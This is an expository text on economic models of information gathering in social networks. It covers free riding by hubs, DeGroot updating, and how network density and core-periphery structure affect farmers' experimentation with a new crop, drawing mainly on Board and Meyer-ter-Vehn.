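With one hub and k = 0.3, the hub's payoff is about 0.19 and everyone else's is 0.39. The hub would also like to free ride, but none of the others has information of their own. The arrangement in the fixed star, where the leaves do all the testing, would break down if people could choose their links, because each leaf would gain 0.2, net of k, by linking to another leaf instead of testing for itself. With fixed links, people depend on whomever they happen to know, so a hub gets information through its many contacts. When people choose their links, they connect to whoever has information, and that agent becomes the hub.

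If one person can gather information with even slightly less effort than the others, that person is the hub in every strict equilibrium, as long as forming links takes little enough effort. This fits the surveys that Galeotti and Goyal cite, in which influential people differ little from others except that they enjoy gathering information and follow it more closely.

The numbers in those surveys fit the model less well. In one study, 20 per cent of 4,000 people were the main source of information for the rest, and in another, 25 per cent of 1,400 were. These minorities are far larger than the handful the model allows in a single group. The surveys may have covered many small groups, each with its own hub, but the percentages alone cannot confirm that. Researchers have also tested the theory in laboratories.

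In equilibrium the hub produces only one unit, because that is all it wants for itself, although each unit benefits everyone. With nine people and the benefit function ln(1 + e), the best amount for the group is 17 units.

The result depends on how people form links. If both sides must agree to a link and share its cost, nobody will link to a person who has nothing to offer, so everyone must produce at least k/(2c). Networks where everyone has the same number of links and produces the same amount can then be equilibria. If people can pay for information, networks with a few hubs become possible again, but the equal networks remain possible.

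Hubs may also produce no information if news travels beyond direct contacts. When it passes along chains without loss, a hub can get all its information from a few producers and pass it on to everyone else. Galeotti and Goyal call such a person a connector. If one person produces information most easily and another is the most sociable, the sociable one becomes the hub and gets all the information from the producer.

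In *Homophily and Specialization in Networks*, Allmis and Merlino (2023) add a second public good to models in which people choose their links, and let people value the two goods differently. Either several people each specialise in one good, or only two people contribute and neither specialises completely. Higher linking costs can raise or lower welfare, because they change who specialises.

### Listening and being heard

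In all these models, a link carries information both ways, so a hub also learns from everyone it informs. Risco (2023), in *Network Effects on Information Acquisition by DeGroot Updaters*, treats the two directions separately. People start with a rough opinion and can spend resources on research to improve it. They then average their own view with those of the people they listen to, using fixed weights, which economists call DeGroot updating.

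People free ride here because they tend to make similar mistakes in their research, perhaps from reading the same sources. If someone's contacts have already done the research, doing it again adds little independent information. If the mistakes were unrelated, nobody would cut back on research. How much research people do depends on whom they listen to, not on how many people listen to them.

Risco describes a network with three core agents who listen equally to themselves and each other, and three outer agents who each give a core agent nine tenths of the weight. Risco measures how far others' research can replace one's own on a scale that runs from 0 to about 0.17 in this example. By Risco's formulas, the outer agents stop doing research at about 0.05, while the core agents still do a great deal. Because the core agents do not listen to the outer agents, they cannot free ride on them, and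 so they do the research that the outer agents use.

The number of contacts can be a poor guide to who does the research. In an eleven-person network that Risco borrows from work on crime, one person connects two groups of five. That person does the most research. The four people directly linked to them have the most contacts but do the least research.

As in the other models, people end up less informed than would be best for the group. To correct this, at least the influential people would have to do more research, which could leave them worse off.

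### How much the predictions depend on the assumptions

A common criticism is that these models allow too many outcomes. The ring of six farmers has five specialised equilibria, and the theory doesn't predict which farmers will explore. Galeotti and Goyal raise this problem with the 2007 model and propose solving it by letting people choose their links, which determines the total amount of information.

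For fixed links, stability removes some equilibria, and the eigenvalue condition shows when only one exists. *On the private provision of public goods on networks* (Allouch, 2015) also proves that a single equilibrium exists, without assuming that effort responds linearly to what neighbours do. López-Pintado (2017) responds to the criticism with agents who adjust their choices over time and have incomplete knowledge of the network. The outcome can still be poor. In the star, for example, stability selects the equilibrium with the lower total payoff.

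The models also leave out time. Everyone chooses once, at the same moment, whereas a farmer can watch a neighbour's first harvest before deciding whether to plant. In *Learning faster or more precisely?*, Wuggenig (2014) studies experimentation over time on a network and finds that missing links can make people experiment more, because information takes longer to reach them. In the dynamic model of Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, people still experiment less when they can learn from their neighbours' successes.

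The assumption that a neighbour's information is a perfect substitute for one's own matters most for the role of hubs. Relaxing it strengthens the case that hubs free ride on a fixed network, because the equilibrium in which only the hub gathers information disappears. But it weakens the law of the few, since Galeotti and Goyal show that hubs can gather all the information only if none is lost between direct contacts. With any loss, people who rely on a hub end up slightly short and gather some themselves.

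If some information also survives a second step, a large enough star network can have an equilibrium in which the hub produces nothing, even when people choose their own links. Suppose 80 per cent of the value of information survives one step and 50 per cent survives two. With nine agents and a link cost of 0.3, each outer agent produces about 0.22 units, and the hub passes on what the others have found.

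## How dense the network is: more discovery or faster news

News takes time to travel, so a farmer at the end of a long chain of acquaintances may do better to plant than to wait for it. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn build this delay into their model and work out what happens as people gain more links.

Time runs continuously, and the new crop is either good for every farmer or bad for every farmer. At each moment a farmer chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and full effort costs c per unit of time. If the crop is good, a farmer at full effort has successes at random moments, one per unit of time on average, and each pays x. A bad crop never succeeds, so one success again proves that the crop is good. From then on the farmer works at full effort and expects profits worth y = (x − c)/r, where r is the rate at which farmers discount the future.

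Farmers see their neighbours' successes but not their neighbours' effort. They may notice that someone has brought a new crop to market or bought a truck, but they don't know who else has been trying and failing. They also don't pass on what they see. If Ama sees Kofi succeed, she starts planting again, but her other neighbours learn nothing until she succeeds too. That takes one unit of time on average, so news moves slowly.

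The paper illustrates its results with x = 4, c = 3 and r = 1/2, so y is 2. A farmer who cared only about the present would need a belief of at least c/x = 0.75 to plant. A farmer with no neighbours keeps exploring until the belief falls to c/(x + y) = 0.5. Suppose everyone starts at 0.7. The lone farmer then explores for about 0.85 units of time. If the crop is good, the chance of a success in that time is 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

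### Why each farmer has a single stopping time

Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn prove that a farmer's best plan is never to explore for a while, pause to see how the neighbours get on, and then try again. Moving the later effort forward brings any success sooner, and if a neighbour succeeds during what would have been the pause, the farmer will be planting afterwards anyway. So one number describes each farmer's plan, the time τ at which they stop if they have seen no success. They start again only if a neighbour succeeds later.

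Suppose neighbours' successes would arrive at a constant rate b if the crop is good. A farmer with belief p keeps exploring as long as

p(x + y·r/(r + b)) > c.

A success gives the farmer x immediately and reveals that the crop is good, which is worth y. But the farmer might soon have learned this from a neighbour anyway, so only the fraction r/(r + b) of y counts as a gain from the farmer's own effort.

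If b is 0.5, that fraction is one half, and the farmer stops at a belief of 0.6 instead of 0.5. If the farmer learned only from their own exploration, the belief would reach 0.6 after 0.44 units of time. But hearing no news from neighbours also lowers the belief, which falls 1.5 times as fast and reaches 0.6 after only 0.29. Expected future news therefore cuts the exploration time from 0.85 to 0.44, and the lack of past news cuts it further to 0.29.

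News that may come before the stopping time discourages exploration more than news that may come after it. If a neighbour succeeds before Ama's stopping time, she plants at that moment regardless of her plan, so planning to explore a little longer gains her nothing. If the neighbour succeeds later, she still keeps the profit from any success of her own in the meantime. In the example, a little extra news just before the stopping time reduces her incentive to continue by twice as much as the same amount just after it.

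### Everyone linked, a line and a tree

In a clique, where everyone sees everyone, whoever stops last expects no further news and so faces the same choice as a lone farmer. The group therefore stops at a belief of 0.5, after 0.85 units of exploration in total, the same amount a lone farmer would do. Ten farmers split this equally, so each explores for 0.085. The equal split is the only equilibrium here because everyone would rather explore early, whereas the static models can have many equilibria with different divisions of labour.

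Adding farmers to the clique speeds up the discovery of a good crop and shares the burden of finding it among more people, but it never raises the 57 per cent chance of discovery. A farmer's expected payoff is 0.39 alone and 0.75 in a clique of ten, and it approaches 0.80 as the clique grows.

Suppose the farmers are on an endless line, each with one neighbour on either side. By the paper's formulas, each explores for about 0.18 units of time, about a fifth as long as a lone farmer would. But there are infinitely many farmers, so if the crop is good, some of them are bound to succeed. After time 0.18, only those who have seen a success are still planting it, and the news spreads outwards from them.

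News spreads along the line at a constant rate. As time passes, it becomes more likely that Kofi has heard something from his other neighbour and is planting again. But if he is planting, he should have had a success by now, and Ama hasn't seen one. On the line these two effects cancel exactly, so until Ama sees a success, she puts the chance that Kofi is planting at about 16 per cent, assuming the crop is good.

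Every farmer in the line eventually learns the truth, but it takes a long time. If the crop is good, a farmer knows it with probability 42 per cent by the time the exploring stops, 57 per cent by time 1.1 and 86 per cent by time 4.5, when a payoff is worth about a tenth of its value at the start. The farmer's expected payoff is 0.80, almost exactly the same as in the very large clique, because the slow spread of news in the line happens to reduce payoffs about as much as the limited exploration in the clique.

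A tree improves on both. Each farmer has n neighbours, and no chain of links leads back to where it began. If a is the chance that a neighbour is at work, given a good crop and no success from that neighbour so far, then after the exploring stops it changes at the rate

da/dt = (n − 2)·a·(1 − a).

With two neighbours this is zero, as on the line. With three or more, a rises, because each neighbour has several others to hear from, and the news speeds up as it travels. With three neighbours, farmers explore for only about 0.08 units of time. By time 1.8 they know about a good crop with probability 86 per cent, and their expected payoff rises to 0.95. With ten neighbours the expected payoff comes within 0.04 of 1.2, the most any network can give every farmer.

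### The most that any network can achieve

Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn measure welfare by the expected payoff of the worst-off agent. The limit is 1.2 because somebody has to be willing to explore.

Suppose a farmer expects a payoff of V from waiting for news. Waiting and exploring both bring a gain only if the crop is good. The farmer's own success brings x + y but replaces whatever waiting would have brought, so the net gain from exploring at the start is p(x + y) − c − V per unit of effort. The farmer waits if V is above p(x + y) − c, which is 0.7 × 6 − 3 = 1.2 in the example. If everyone expected more than 1.2 from waiting, nobody would explore, and there would be no news to wait for. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn prove that farmers who do explore can't get more than p(x + y) − c either.

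Nobody can do better than learn the truth immediately, which is worth py = 1.4 here. The welfare benchmark is the smaller of the two numbers. It is "second-best" because a planner who could order people to explore might do better.

### Theorem 1: large random networks

The main theorem concerns networks in which a large number of farmers, I, are linked at random and all have nearly the same number of links, n. Farmers know how the network was formed but not who their neighbours' neighbours are. If n stays fixed as the population grows, the network around any one farmer looks like a tree. At the other extreme, n is a fixed share of the population, and if that share is 1, the network is a clique. In between, n grows more slowly than the population, for example in proportion to log I.

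As the network becomes denser, the group never produces more information in total, and above a certain density it produces less. Welfare first rises to the benchmark and stays there as long as the number of neighbours grows without limit but remains a negligible share of the population. Once that share is no longer negligible, welfare falls.

The threshold for information depends on how quickly news can cross the network. Each farmer who sees a success soon has their own, which about n more farmers see. The number of farmers who know therefore grows exponentially at rate n, and news of a single success takes about log I / n units of time to reach a typical farmer. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn call this time the time-diameter. With I = 1,000 farmers and n = 20 neighbours each, it is about 0.35.

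Now imagine a farmer who is certain to learn the truth after a delay of σ. If σ is long enough, even this certainty is not enough to make the farmer wait. The critical delay σ* solves

p(x + (1 − e^(−rσ*))·y) = c,

which gives about 0.31 in the example. Everyone eventually learns the truth if the time-diameter is at least σ*, so that n is at most log I / σ*, or about 3.2 log I. This comes to about 22 neighbours in a population of a thousand and 45 in a population of a million, although the theorem is exact only in the limit of very large networks.

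Below the threshold, news from a single success would take longer than 0.31 to arrive, so farmers would rather explore. Their exploration produces many successes scattered across the network, so news has a shorter distance to travel. Exploration increases until the typical farmer hears of a success after exactly 0.31, however sparse the network is within this range.

Above the threshold density, news would arrive so soon that nobody would explore if it were certain to come. Farmers therefore explore less, until the news is just uncertain enough to make exploring worthwhile. The sooner the news would arrive, the less certain it must be. In the example, the chance that the group discovers a good crop, discounted for the delay, is always 6/7. The benefit from waiting is therefore the same at every density in this range, and so is welfare.

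| Neighbours per farmer | Chance that a good crop is discovered | When farmers know about it | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (line) | 100% | 86% by time 4.5 | 0.80 |
| 3 (tree) | 100% | 86% by time 1.8 | 0.95 |
| 3.2 log I | 100% | at time 0.31 | 1.20 |
| 5 log I | 95% | at time 0.20 | 1.20 |
| 10 log I | 90% | at time 0.10 | 1.20 |
| More than any multiple of log I, but a negligible share of everyone | 86% | at once | 1.20 |
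| 10% of everyone | 79% | at once | 1.10 |
| Half of everyone | 65% | at once | 0.91 |
| Everyone (clique) | 57% | at once | 0.80 |

As the network gets denser, from 3.2 log I neighbours to the 86 per cent row, the group becomes increasingly likely to miss a good crop, but nobody's expected payoff falls because news arrives earlier. Comparing these networks only by welfare would therefore not reveal the loss of knowledge.

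The flat stretch arises because farmers are indifferent between exploring and waiting, as in the two-season village with random contacts. Welfare starts to fall when each farmer sees a noticeable share of everyone's exploration before stopping. This kind of news crowds out exploration most.

If the initial belief is above 0.75, exploring is worthwhile in itself at first, so everyone explores a little, whatever they expect to learn from their neighbours. The group then learns the truth as long as each farmer's neighbours are a negligible share of the population. A clique can still fail to learn it. For example, with an initial belief of 0.8, a very large clique discovers a good crop with probability 75 per cent.

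Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn suggest testing real networks without measuring any of this, by asking whether a farmer would be happy to explore even knowing that some other farmers had already succeeded. If so, the network is sparse and faster communication tends to raise welfare. If the farmer would rather wait for the news, the group will not learn the truth for certain, and more links may lower welfare. They also cite Fetter and colleagues (2020), who found that when shale gas firms had to disclose more about the chemicals they used, they learned more from each other but innovated less.

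In a 2022 draft of the paper, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn also found that farmers in a tree where everyone has n neighbours are better off if links run one way, so that the people they watch are watching somebody else. But one extra two-way link would help them more. When a farmer's neighbours are linked to each other in triangles, the farmer is worse off than in a tree with the same number of neighbours but better off than in a tree with one fewer. Losing one neighbour hardly matters to a farmer with seventy, so in this model clustering hardly matters to that farmer either.

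### If neighbours can see each other's effort

Farmers in Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's model stop experimenting abruptly, whereas players in Keller, Rady and Cripps's model stop gradually because they see each other's effort. If one player tries harder than expected and fails, the others become more pessimistic and do less. This discouragement makes free riding stronger, and the farmers avoid it because nobody sees them fail.

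Visible effort creates a further complication on a network. If Ama sees Kofi planting, she may conclude that one of his other neighbours has succeeded. Wuggenig's paper avoids this problem by assuming that verified reports of every result travel one link per period. Agents explore for at most two periods and then only pass on reports. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn cite a 2015 version of the paper under the name Salish.

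Here too, delay encourages exploration. Suppose there are twelve agents, a trial of a good option succeeds one time in five, and the discount factor is 0.9. A lone agent explores if it believes the option is good with a probability above about 0.26. For everyone to explore at full effort, that probability must exceed 0.46 in the complete network but only 0.34 in a ring. Wuggenig proves that agents in a ring never explore less than in the complete network, so they are less likely to abandon a good option by mistake.

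The extra exploration does not make the ring's agents better off, though. At beliefs where they divide their effort between the two options, the extra exploration exactly offsets the slower news, so their payoffs equal those in the complete network. At higher beliefs, where everyone explores fully in the first period, the complete network is better because news travels faster in it. These results are for symmetric equilibria and assume that a failed first period ends all exploration and that links are free. If each link has a price, the ring may be better because it has fewer links.

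Wuggenig also cites Bimpikis and Drakopoulos (2014), who show that the players in Keller, Rady and Cripps's model can reach full efficiency if someone collects their results and releases them after the right delay. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn consider a clique in which everyone sees all successes after a fixed delay. If the delay is longer than σ*, the group learns the truth but welfare is below the benchmark. If it is shorter, the reverse is true. A large random network can achieve both learning and benchmark welfare because its delay adjusts to how much people explore.

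There is some laboratory evidence that visible effort has the opposite effect on people. In Brütt's (2025) *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, pairs of participants worked on a project of unknown quality in two stages, and only some could see their partner's effort. The theory predicted that these participants would explore less, but they explored more. They became more pessimistic when they learned that their partner had tried and failed, and they expected their partner to react in the same way, but they didn't reduce their early effort because of it. Brütt thinks they were leading by example. The results may not carry over to the farmers in the network, because a breakthrough paid both partners, whereas farmers profit only from their own harvests.

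### If only the planting is visible

People explore too little when they can see each other's successes, but they may explore too much when they see only each other's planting. Renault and colleagues attribute the excess to a kind of deception. A farmer who has had no success may keep planting to encourage a neighbour by appearing successful, and then learn from what the neighbour does next.

The neighbour allows for this possibility, so the deception has a limited effect, and the pair always stops trying a bad crop eventually. But in every equilibrium, with or without randomising, the pair makes at least as many trials as it would if harvests were visible. In the opening example, any equilibrium without randomising has between three and six trials instead of two, so the pair may now explore too much.

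This does not apply directly to a village, because Renault and colleagues study only two players and their argument needs time to pass in separate steps. In continuous time, players could signal to each other without giving up any payoff by switching back and forth between the options in an instant. In a larger network, a farmer would have to guess whether a neighbour's planting reflected the neighbour's own harvest or somebody else's.

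### If a success is not proof

The model also assumes that a single success is conclusive evidence. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn argue that the long-run result does not need this assumption. If successes are only strong evidence, a farmer can still have enough of them to outweigh any amount of discouraging news from others, and the truth can then spread. But the finding that more exploration by others always reduces one's own does depend on successes being conclusive. They cite a model of trading by Duffie, Malamud and Manso (2014), in which signals are imperfect and people may gather more information because others do.

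Sadler (2020), in *Innovation adoption and collective experimentation*, studies a case in which evidence builds up gradually and agents on any network update their beliefs by a simple rule, without looking ahead. In Sadler's 2014 model, as Wuggenig describes it, each agent assumes that the neighbours share their belief and learns nothing from what the neighbours do. When a network spreads information well, agents agree sooner but are more likely to agree on the wrong answer. Outcomes are therefore less predictable in dense or centralised networks, and Sadler recommends that anyone trying to get an innovation adopted start with people who have no links to each other.

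These agents do not free ride, since they never consider what they might learn later. In a dense network, however, early bad luck can reach everybody at the same time and make them all give up together. Denser networks are more prone to error in both models, and because the models are so different, the result is more credible than it would be from either one alone.

The gain in speed from a denser network may also be limited when people see only each other's actions. In Brandl's (2025) *The Social Learning Barrier*, people receive private signals over time and repeatedly watch what others do. The slowest learner's speed has an upper bound that does not depend on the number of people, their strategies or the network. A planner who told everyone how to behave could get all of them close to this bound in a large enough network where information can flow from anyone to anyone else.

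### If some people have more links than others

Theorem 1 covers networks where everyone has the same number of contacts. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn point out that when these numbers differ, learning can also fail because some people are cut off. In an Erdős–Rényi network with a fixed average number of contacts, some people have no contacts and others belong to small groups with no links to the rest, so they never hear what people in the large component discover. Everyone can learn the truth only if the average number of contacts grows with the population, but no faster than the threshold allows.

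Unequal degrees also make it harder to justify the assumption that farmers do not know how many neighbours they have. If they do know, farmers with different numbers of neighbours stop at different times, and each stopping time depends on all the others, so the effect of an extra link is difficult to work out. Core-periphery networks are a manageable case because they have only two kinds of position and therefore two stopping times.

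## Hubs as brokers: core and periphery

The smallest core-periphery network is the star. Suppose Ama is linked to every other farmer in the village, and the others (the leaves) are linked only to her. The model and numbers are the same as before, including the starting belief of 0.7.

Ama sees every success in the village as soon as it happens, while each leaf sees only Ama's. If Kofi, one of the leaves, succeeds, the other leaves hear of it only when Ama has a success of her own. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn call agents in this position information brokers.

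### A hub that does not explore

If Ama has enough leaves, she does no exploring herself. At a belief of 0.7 a trial loses money at first, and she can count on one of the leaves to find out soon whether the crop is good. By the paper's formulas, about ten leaves are enough. Each explores for about 0.23 units of time, compared with 0.85 for a lone farmer. Together they explore for up to 2.3 units, and if the crop is good, they have a 90 per cent chance of discovering it, compared with 57 per cent for a clique of any size.

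While the leaves are exploring, Kofi thinks it increasingly likely that Ama has seen a success and is planting. When he stops exploring, he puts the chance at 86 per cent, assuming the crop is good. After that, every moment without a success from Ama suggests that she has heard nothing, and his estimate falls to 69 per cent after one unit of time, 45 per cent after two and 23 per cent after three.

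As the number of leaves grows without limit, each one's exploration time falls to about 0.13, but their total exploration becomes so large that somebody discovers a good crop almost at once. Ama then expects a payoff of 1.40, the value of knowing the truth from the start, and each leaf expects 0.95. A leaf with a single contact therefore does better than a farmer in a very large clique, who sees everybody but expects only 0.80.

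The leaves do better because Ama is slow to pass on the successes she sees. If she announced each one immediately, the star would work exactly like a clique, and her own payoff would fall to 0.80 as well. The star's advantage over the clique does not depend on hidden effort. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn note that the star still gathers more information than the clique in Wuggenig's model, where neighbours can see each other's effort.

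### Why core agents explore less and do better

A larger core-periphery network has several agents in Ama's position. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn prove that in any equilibrium all core agents stop exploring at the same time, and all leaves stop together later. Core agents also have higher payoffs than leaves.

The core stops exploring first. Suppose instead that Ama, in the core, explored at least as long as Kofi, a leaf. By the time she stops, he has stopped too, so one more trial isn't worth its cost to him. Ama knows everything Kofi knows, and always will, because he sees only his own successes and the core's, while she sees those and the other leaves' successes. More information, whether a farmer already has it or will get it later, makes the farmer's own trial worth less. One more trial is therefore worth even less to Ama than to Kofi, so she should have stopped earlier.

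This argument depends on comparing everything the two farmers know, including what they learn from their own trials, not only the news they get from others. If Ama were the only one exploring, she would get no news from anyone, yet she would know exactly as much as the leaves.

The difference in payoffs follows from the stopping times. Ama and Kofi each learn from all of the other's exploration, but Kofi explores for longer. Ama also sees the other leaves' successes immediately, while Kofi has to wait for a core agent to repeat them. She therefore gets more news from others at every date, and more news always raises a farmer's payoff.

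The static star also has an equilibrium in which the hub does all the exploring and the leaves free ride. The dynamic model has no such equilibrium, because the hub always explores less than the leaves.

The same proof covers a wider family, the nested split graphs. In these networks, a farmer with more links than another is linked to all of the other's neighbours, apart from herself. Suppose that in a village of six, Ama is linked to everyone, Kofi is linked to Ama, Esi and Yaw, and Abena and Kwame are linked only to Ama. Ama then has 5 links, Kofi has 3, Esi and Yaw have 2 each, and Abena and Kwame have 1 each. Each farmer sees everything that those with fewer links see, so exploration rises and payoffs fall from Ama down to Abena and Kwame.

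Without nesting, degree is a less reliable guide to who explores more. A farmer with three contacts who know nobody else may hear less than a farmer with two contacts who are both hubs, and in that case it is unclear which of them explores more.

### How large the core can be

News reaches the leaves faster when there are more core agents, because any core agent can pass it on by succeeding. Whether the leaves still explore depends on how fast the news reaches them.

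Suppose there are so many leaves that the core learns the truth immediately. If the crop is good, all κ core agents plant from then on, and a leaf sees their successes at a rate of κ per unit of time. A leaf's own discovery is then worth only the fraction r/(r + κ) of y. The critical core size κ* is the one that leaves a farmer just indifferent about a first trial:

p₀(x + y·r/(r + κ*)) = c,

where p₀ is the initial belief. With the example's numbers this is 0.7 × (4 + 1/(0.5 + κ*)) = 3, and κ* is exactly 3.

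Theorem 2 in Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's paper says what happens as the number of leaves grows without limit. If the initial belief is too low for planting to pay for itself at first, everyone eventually learns the truth as long as there are at most κ* core agents. Welfare reaches the benchmark of 1.2 if the core has at least κ* agents but remains a negligible share of the population. For the running example, the paper's formulas give the following:

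| Core agents | Chance that a good crop is discovered | Chance that a leaf knows about it by time 0.5 | Leaf's payoff | Core agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (star) | 100% | 47% | 0.95 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 100% | 64% | 1.12 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 100% | 78% | 1.20 | 1.40 |
| 4 | 96% | 83% | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 90% | 89% | 1.20 | 1.26 |
| Very many, but a negligible share of everyone | 86% | 86% | 1.20 | 1.20 |
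| 10% of everyone | 81% | 81% | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Half of everyone | 67% | 67% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Everyone (clique) | 57% | 57% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With one or two core agents, news travels so slowly that every leaf explores for a while, even if the core is certain to know the truth. There are so many leaves that one of them is bound to discover a good crop. A second core agent is worth 0.17 to each leaf, and a third is worth another 0.08.

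With more than three core agents, the leaves explore just little enough that the truth remains in doubt. As in the denser random networks, faster news exactly offsets this, so the leaves' payoff stays at 1.20. Core agents are worse off because they would have heard of any discovery immediately anyway. With ten core agents, each has an expected payoff of 1.26 instead of 1.40. The benchmark doesn't reflect this loss because it is based only on the payoff of the worst-off agents.

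Once core agents make up a noticeable share of the population, they explore too, and all agents get a lot of news before they stop exploring. News that arrives this early crowds out exploration the most. The leaves' payoffs then fall as well, and as the core grows, the network gradually turns into a clique.

The critical size is sensitive to how hopeful people are. The equation for κ* can be rewritten as

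κ* = p₀(x − c)/(c − p₀x) − r.

The denominator is the loss a farmer expects from planting at first. It shrinks to zero as the belief approaches 0.75, so κ* grows without limit. κ* is about 1.1 at a belief of 0.65, 3 at 0.70, 5.5 at 0.72 and 18 at 0.74. At 0.60 it is 0.5, so even a single hub spreads news too fast for the village to be sure of learning the truth. A village is unlikely to know its own beliefs to the nearest hundredth, so the model is a poor guide to exactly how many hubs it should have. The more general prediction, that a more doubtful village can have fewer hubs and still be sure of learning the truth, is easier to use.

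### Why the truth and the benchmark exclude each other

At a belief of 0.70, a very large star always discovers a good crop, but the leaves get only 0.95, against a benchmark of 1.20. At 0.60, the star discovers a good crop with a probability of only 75 per cent, but the leaves get the full benchmark of 0.60. The leaves are still better off at 0.70, where the benchmark is twice as high.

The two goals conflict because exploring lowers a farmer's payoff. Farmers can reach the benchmark payoff only if each one's exploration shrinks to almost nothing as the population grows. But for the population to learn the truth for certain, its total exploration must grow without limit. Both can happen if the number of farmers grows faster than each one's exploration shrinks, and both do happen in random networks over a wide range of densities.

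They do so because the delay before news arrives depends on how much they explore. The more farmers explore, the closer the nearest discovery is and the sooner they hear of it, which weakens their reason to explore. The news therefore ends up arriving at the time σ* that leaves them just willing to explore.

In a core-periphery network, any two leaves are exactly two links apart. Once the core knows the truth, further discoveries don't bring the news to a leaf any sooner, because the leaf still has to wait for a core agent to succeed. The delay depends only on the number of core agents. If that number is below κ*, the leaves choose to explore, lose payoff by doing so and miss the benchmark. If it is above κ*, they hold back and the truth may never be discovered. Only a core of exactly κ* agents avoids both problems. Because the number of core agents must be whole, this is possible in the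 running example, where κ* is 3, but not at a belief of 0.72, where κ* is 5.5.

Above a belief of 0.75, the conflict disappears, since people explore a little whatever they expect to hear. The core can then meet both goals if it grows without limit as the population grows but remains a negligible share of it. For example, the size of the core could be the square root of the population, which is a thousand people in a million.

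Core-periphery networks do need fewer links. With three core agents, farmers have about six links each on average, and the leaves reach the benchmark exactly. In random networks where everyone has the same number of links, that number has to grow without limit to reach the benchmark. But nearly all the links in the core-periphery network connect to one of the three core agents, and the model places no burden on them for maintaining these links.

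The result also depends on every leaf having a link to every core agent. Economists use core-periphery networks to describe financial markets, with dealers or banks in the core, but a small dealer might trade with only one large dealer. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn point out that a leaf with a single contact can't receive news at a rate above 1, however many core agents there are. In the example, such a leaf can expect at most 0.95, the same as in the star.

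### Why news slows down in one network and speeds up in the other

As before, let a be the probability Kofi gives to a given contact being at work if the crop is good and he has seen no success. After exploration stops, a changes at the rate (n − 2)·a·(1 − a) in a tree where everyone has n neighbours, which is what a sparse random network looks like from close up, so it rises when n > 2. In a core-periphery network with K core agents, the rate is −K·a·(1 − a), so a falls.

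The odds that a contact is at work are a/(1 − a). Per unit of time, these odds grow by a factor of about 2.7 with three neighbours in a tree, shrink by the same factor with one core agent, and shrink by a factor of about 55 with four core agents.

In the tree, the number of people who could tell Kofi the news keeps growing. In a core-periphery network it never exceeds K, because a leaf that succeeds tells only the core, which already knew. Those K people all heard about the leaves' discoveries at the same time, so if none of them has had a success after a while, they have probably heard nothing.

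In the limit of very many leaves, with at most κ* core agents, the core is certain to have heard about a good crop, so the news reaches Kofi at a constant rate of K.

### When degrees differ in other ways

Most real networks are neither regular nor split neatly into a core and a periphery, and much less is known about them.

The group as a whole cannot learn the truth if some people are cut off. In an Erdős–Rényi network with an average of three contacts, about 5 per cent of people have no contacts and about 6 per cent are outside the giant component. If the crop is good, a farmer who knows that they have no contacts discovers this with probability 57 per cent. Farmers who don't know that they have no contacts do worse, because they stop experimenting as early as everyone else and wait for news that never comes.

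Outcomes are harder to predict when people know how many contacts they have. Each person's problem stays simple, because Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn's proof that a farmer chooses a single stopping time also holds for farmers who know their own degree. Some equilibrium always exists, but it is hard to work out how the farmers' stopping times depend on one another.

When all farmers have the same position in the network, there is only one time at which they are all content to stop exploring, because each wants to stop sooner if the others explore longer. When farmers have twenty different degrees, we have to solve for twenty stopping times jointly.

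Suppose some farmers have three contacts and others have ten, and those with ten gain an eleventh. They would tend to explore less, so their contacts hear less at first and may explore more. That gives the well-connected farmers a reason to explore even less, but news also travels faster through them, which discourages everybody from exploring. Total exploration could rise or fall, and there is no general rule for which. The problem is hard even for a ring of four farmers, each with two contacts. Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn know that farmers opposite each other must stop exploring at the same time, but cannot prove that both pairs stop together.

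Their 2024 companion paper, *Simple Contagion Dynamics in Tree-Like Networks*, studies networks with unequal but finite degrees. It also shows that when all degrees are equal, the spread of news and the equilibrium in a large random network converge to those in an infinite tree. The results for sparse networks rely on this convergence, which makes the calculations for the line and the tree good approximations for large finite villages.

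*Learning Dynamics in Social Networks* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2021) presents an earlier model that allows several types of agent with different patterns of links. It is easier to solve because people arrive one after another and each decides once whether to gather information, looking only at the immediate payoff. As in the trees, people learn more when links run one way and less when their contacts know each other. But nobody puts off exploring in the hope of later news, so the model cannot show how unequal degrees affect that kind of free riding.

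Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2012), in *Strategic Learning and the Topology of Social Networks*, study strategic agents who start with private information instead of exploring, and who repeatedly choose between two actions. If a large network meets a condition they call egalitarianism, its members learn the truth with high probability in every equilibrium, even when each person's own information is weak. The condition holds, for example, if all links are two-way and there is a cap on how many anyone can have. They also give examples of unequal networks with equilibria in which learning fails.

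A star with infinitely many leaves breaks any such cap, yet at a belief of 0.70 all its farmers eventually learn whether the crop is good. This is consistent with the result of Mossel and colleagues, who show only that learning can fail in unequal networks. Their agents have to infer what others know from what others do, whereas in the star each leaf can make its own discovery, and the first success proves to everyone who sees it that the crop is good.

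## Unequal meeting rates: the well connected search, the rest produce

When farmers have many different degrees, each one's stopping time depends on all the others', which makes the equilibrium hard to work out. Perego and Yuksel (2016), in *Searching For Information and the Diffusion of Knowledge*, avoid this problem by replacing fixed links with random meetings, where some people can meet others much more often than the rest do.

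Suppose the villagers want to know whether a new crop suits their land, and at first they think the chances are even. Each has to decide once, at a random time, whether to switch to it. Until then, they can either work, learning first-hand from test plots, or search, asking other people what they know. Villagers who have decided drop out, and new ones who face the same question replace them.

Work corresponds to exploration and search to free riding. Unlike in the earlier models, a test plot loses no money here, so villagers who work give up only the chance to ask around.

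### Who works and who searches

We can think of a villager's evidence as a noisy running score that drifts towards the truth. It drifts at the same speed η_w for everyone who works, and at speed xη_s for someone who searches, where x is the person's meeting rate and η_s is what an average meeting adds. Perego and Yuksel call η_s the quality of social information.

A villager who wants to make the right decision should choose whichever activity moves the score faster. How sure they already are makes no difference to this choice, because it changes the value of both activities in the same proportion. So villagers search if xη_s is above η_w and work if it is below. The threshold is

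x* = η_w / η_s.

Villagers with a meeting rate above x* search until they have to decide, and the others work until they have to decide.

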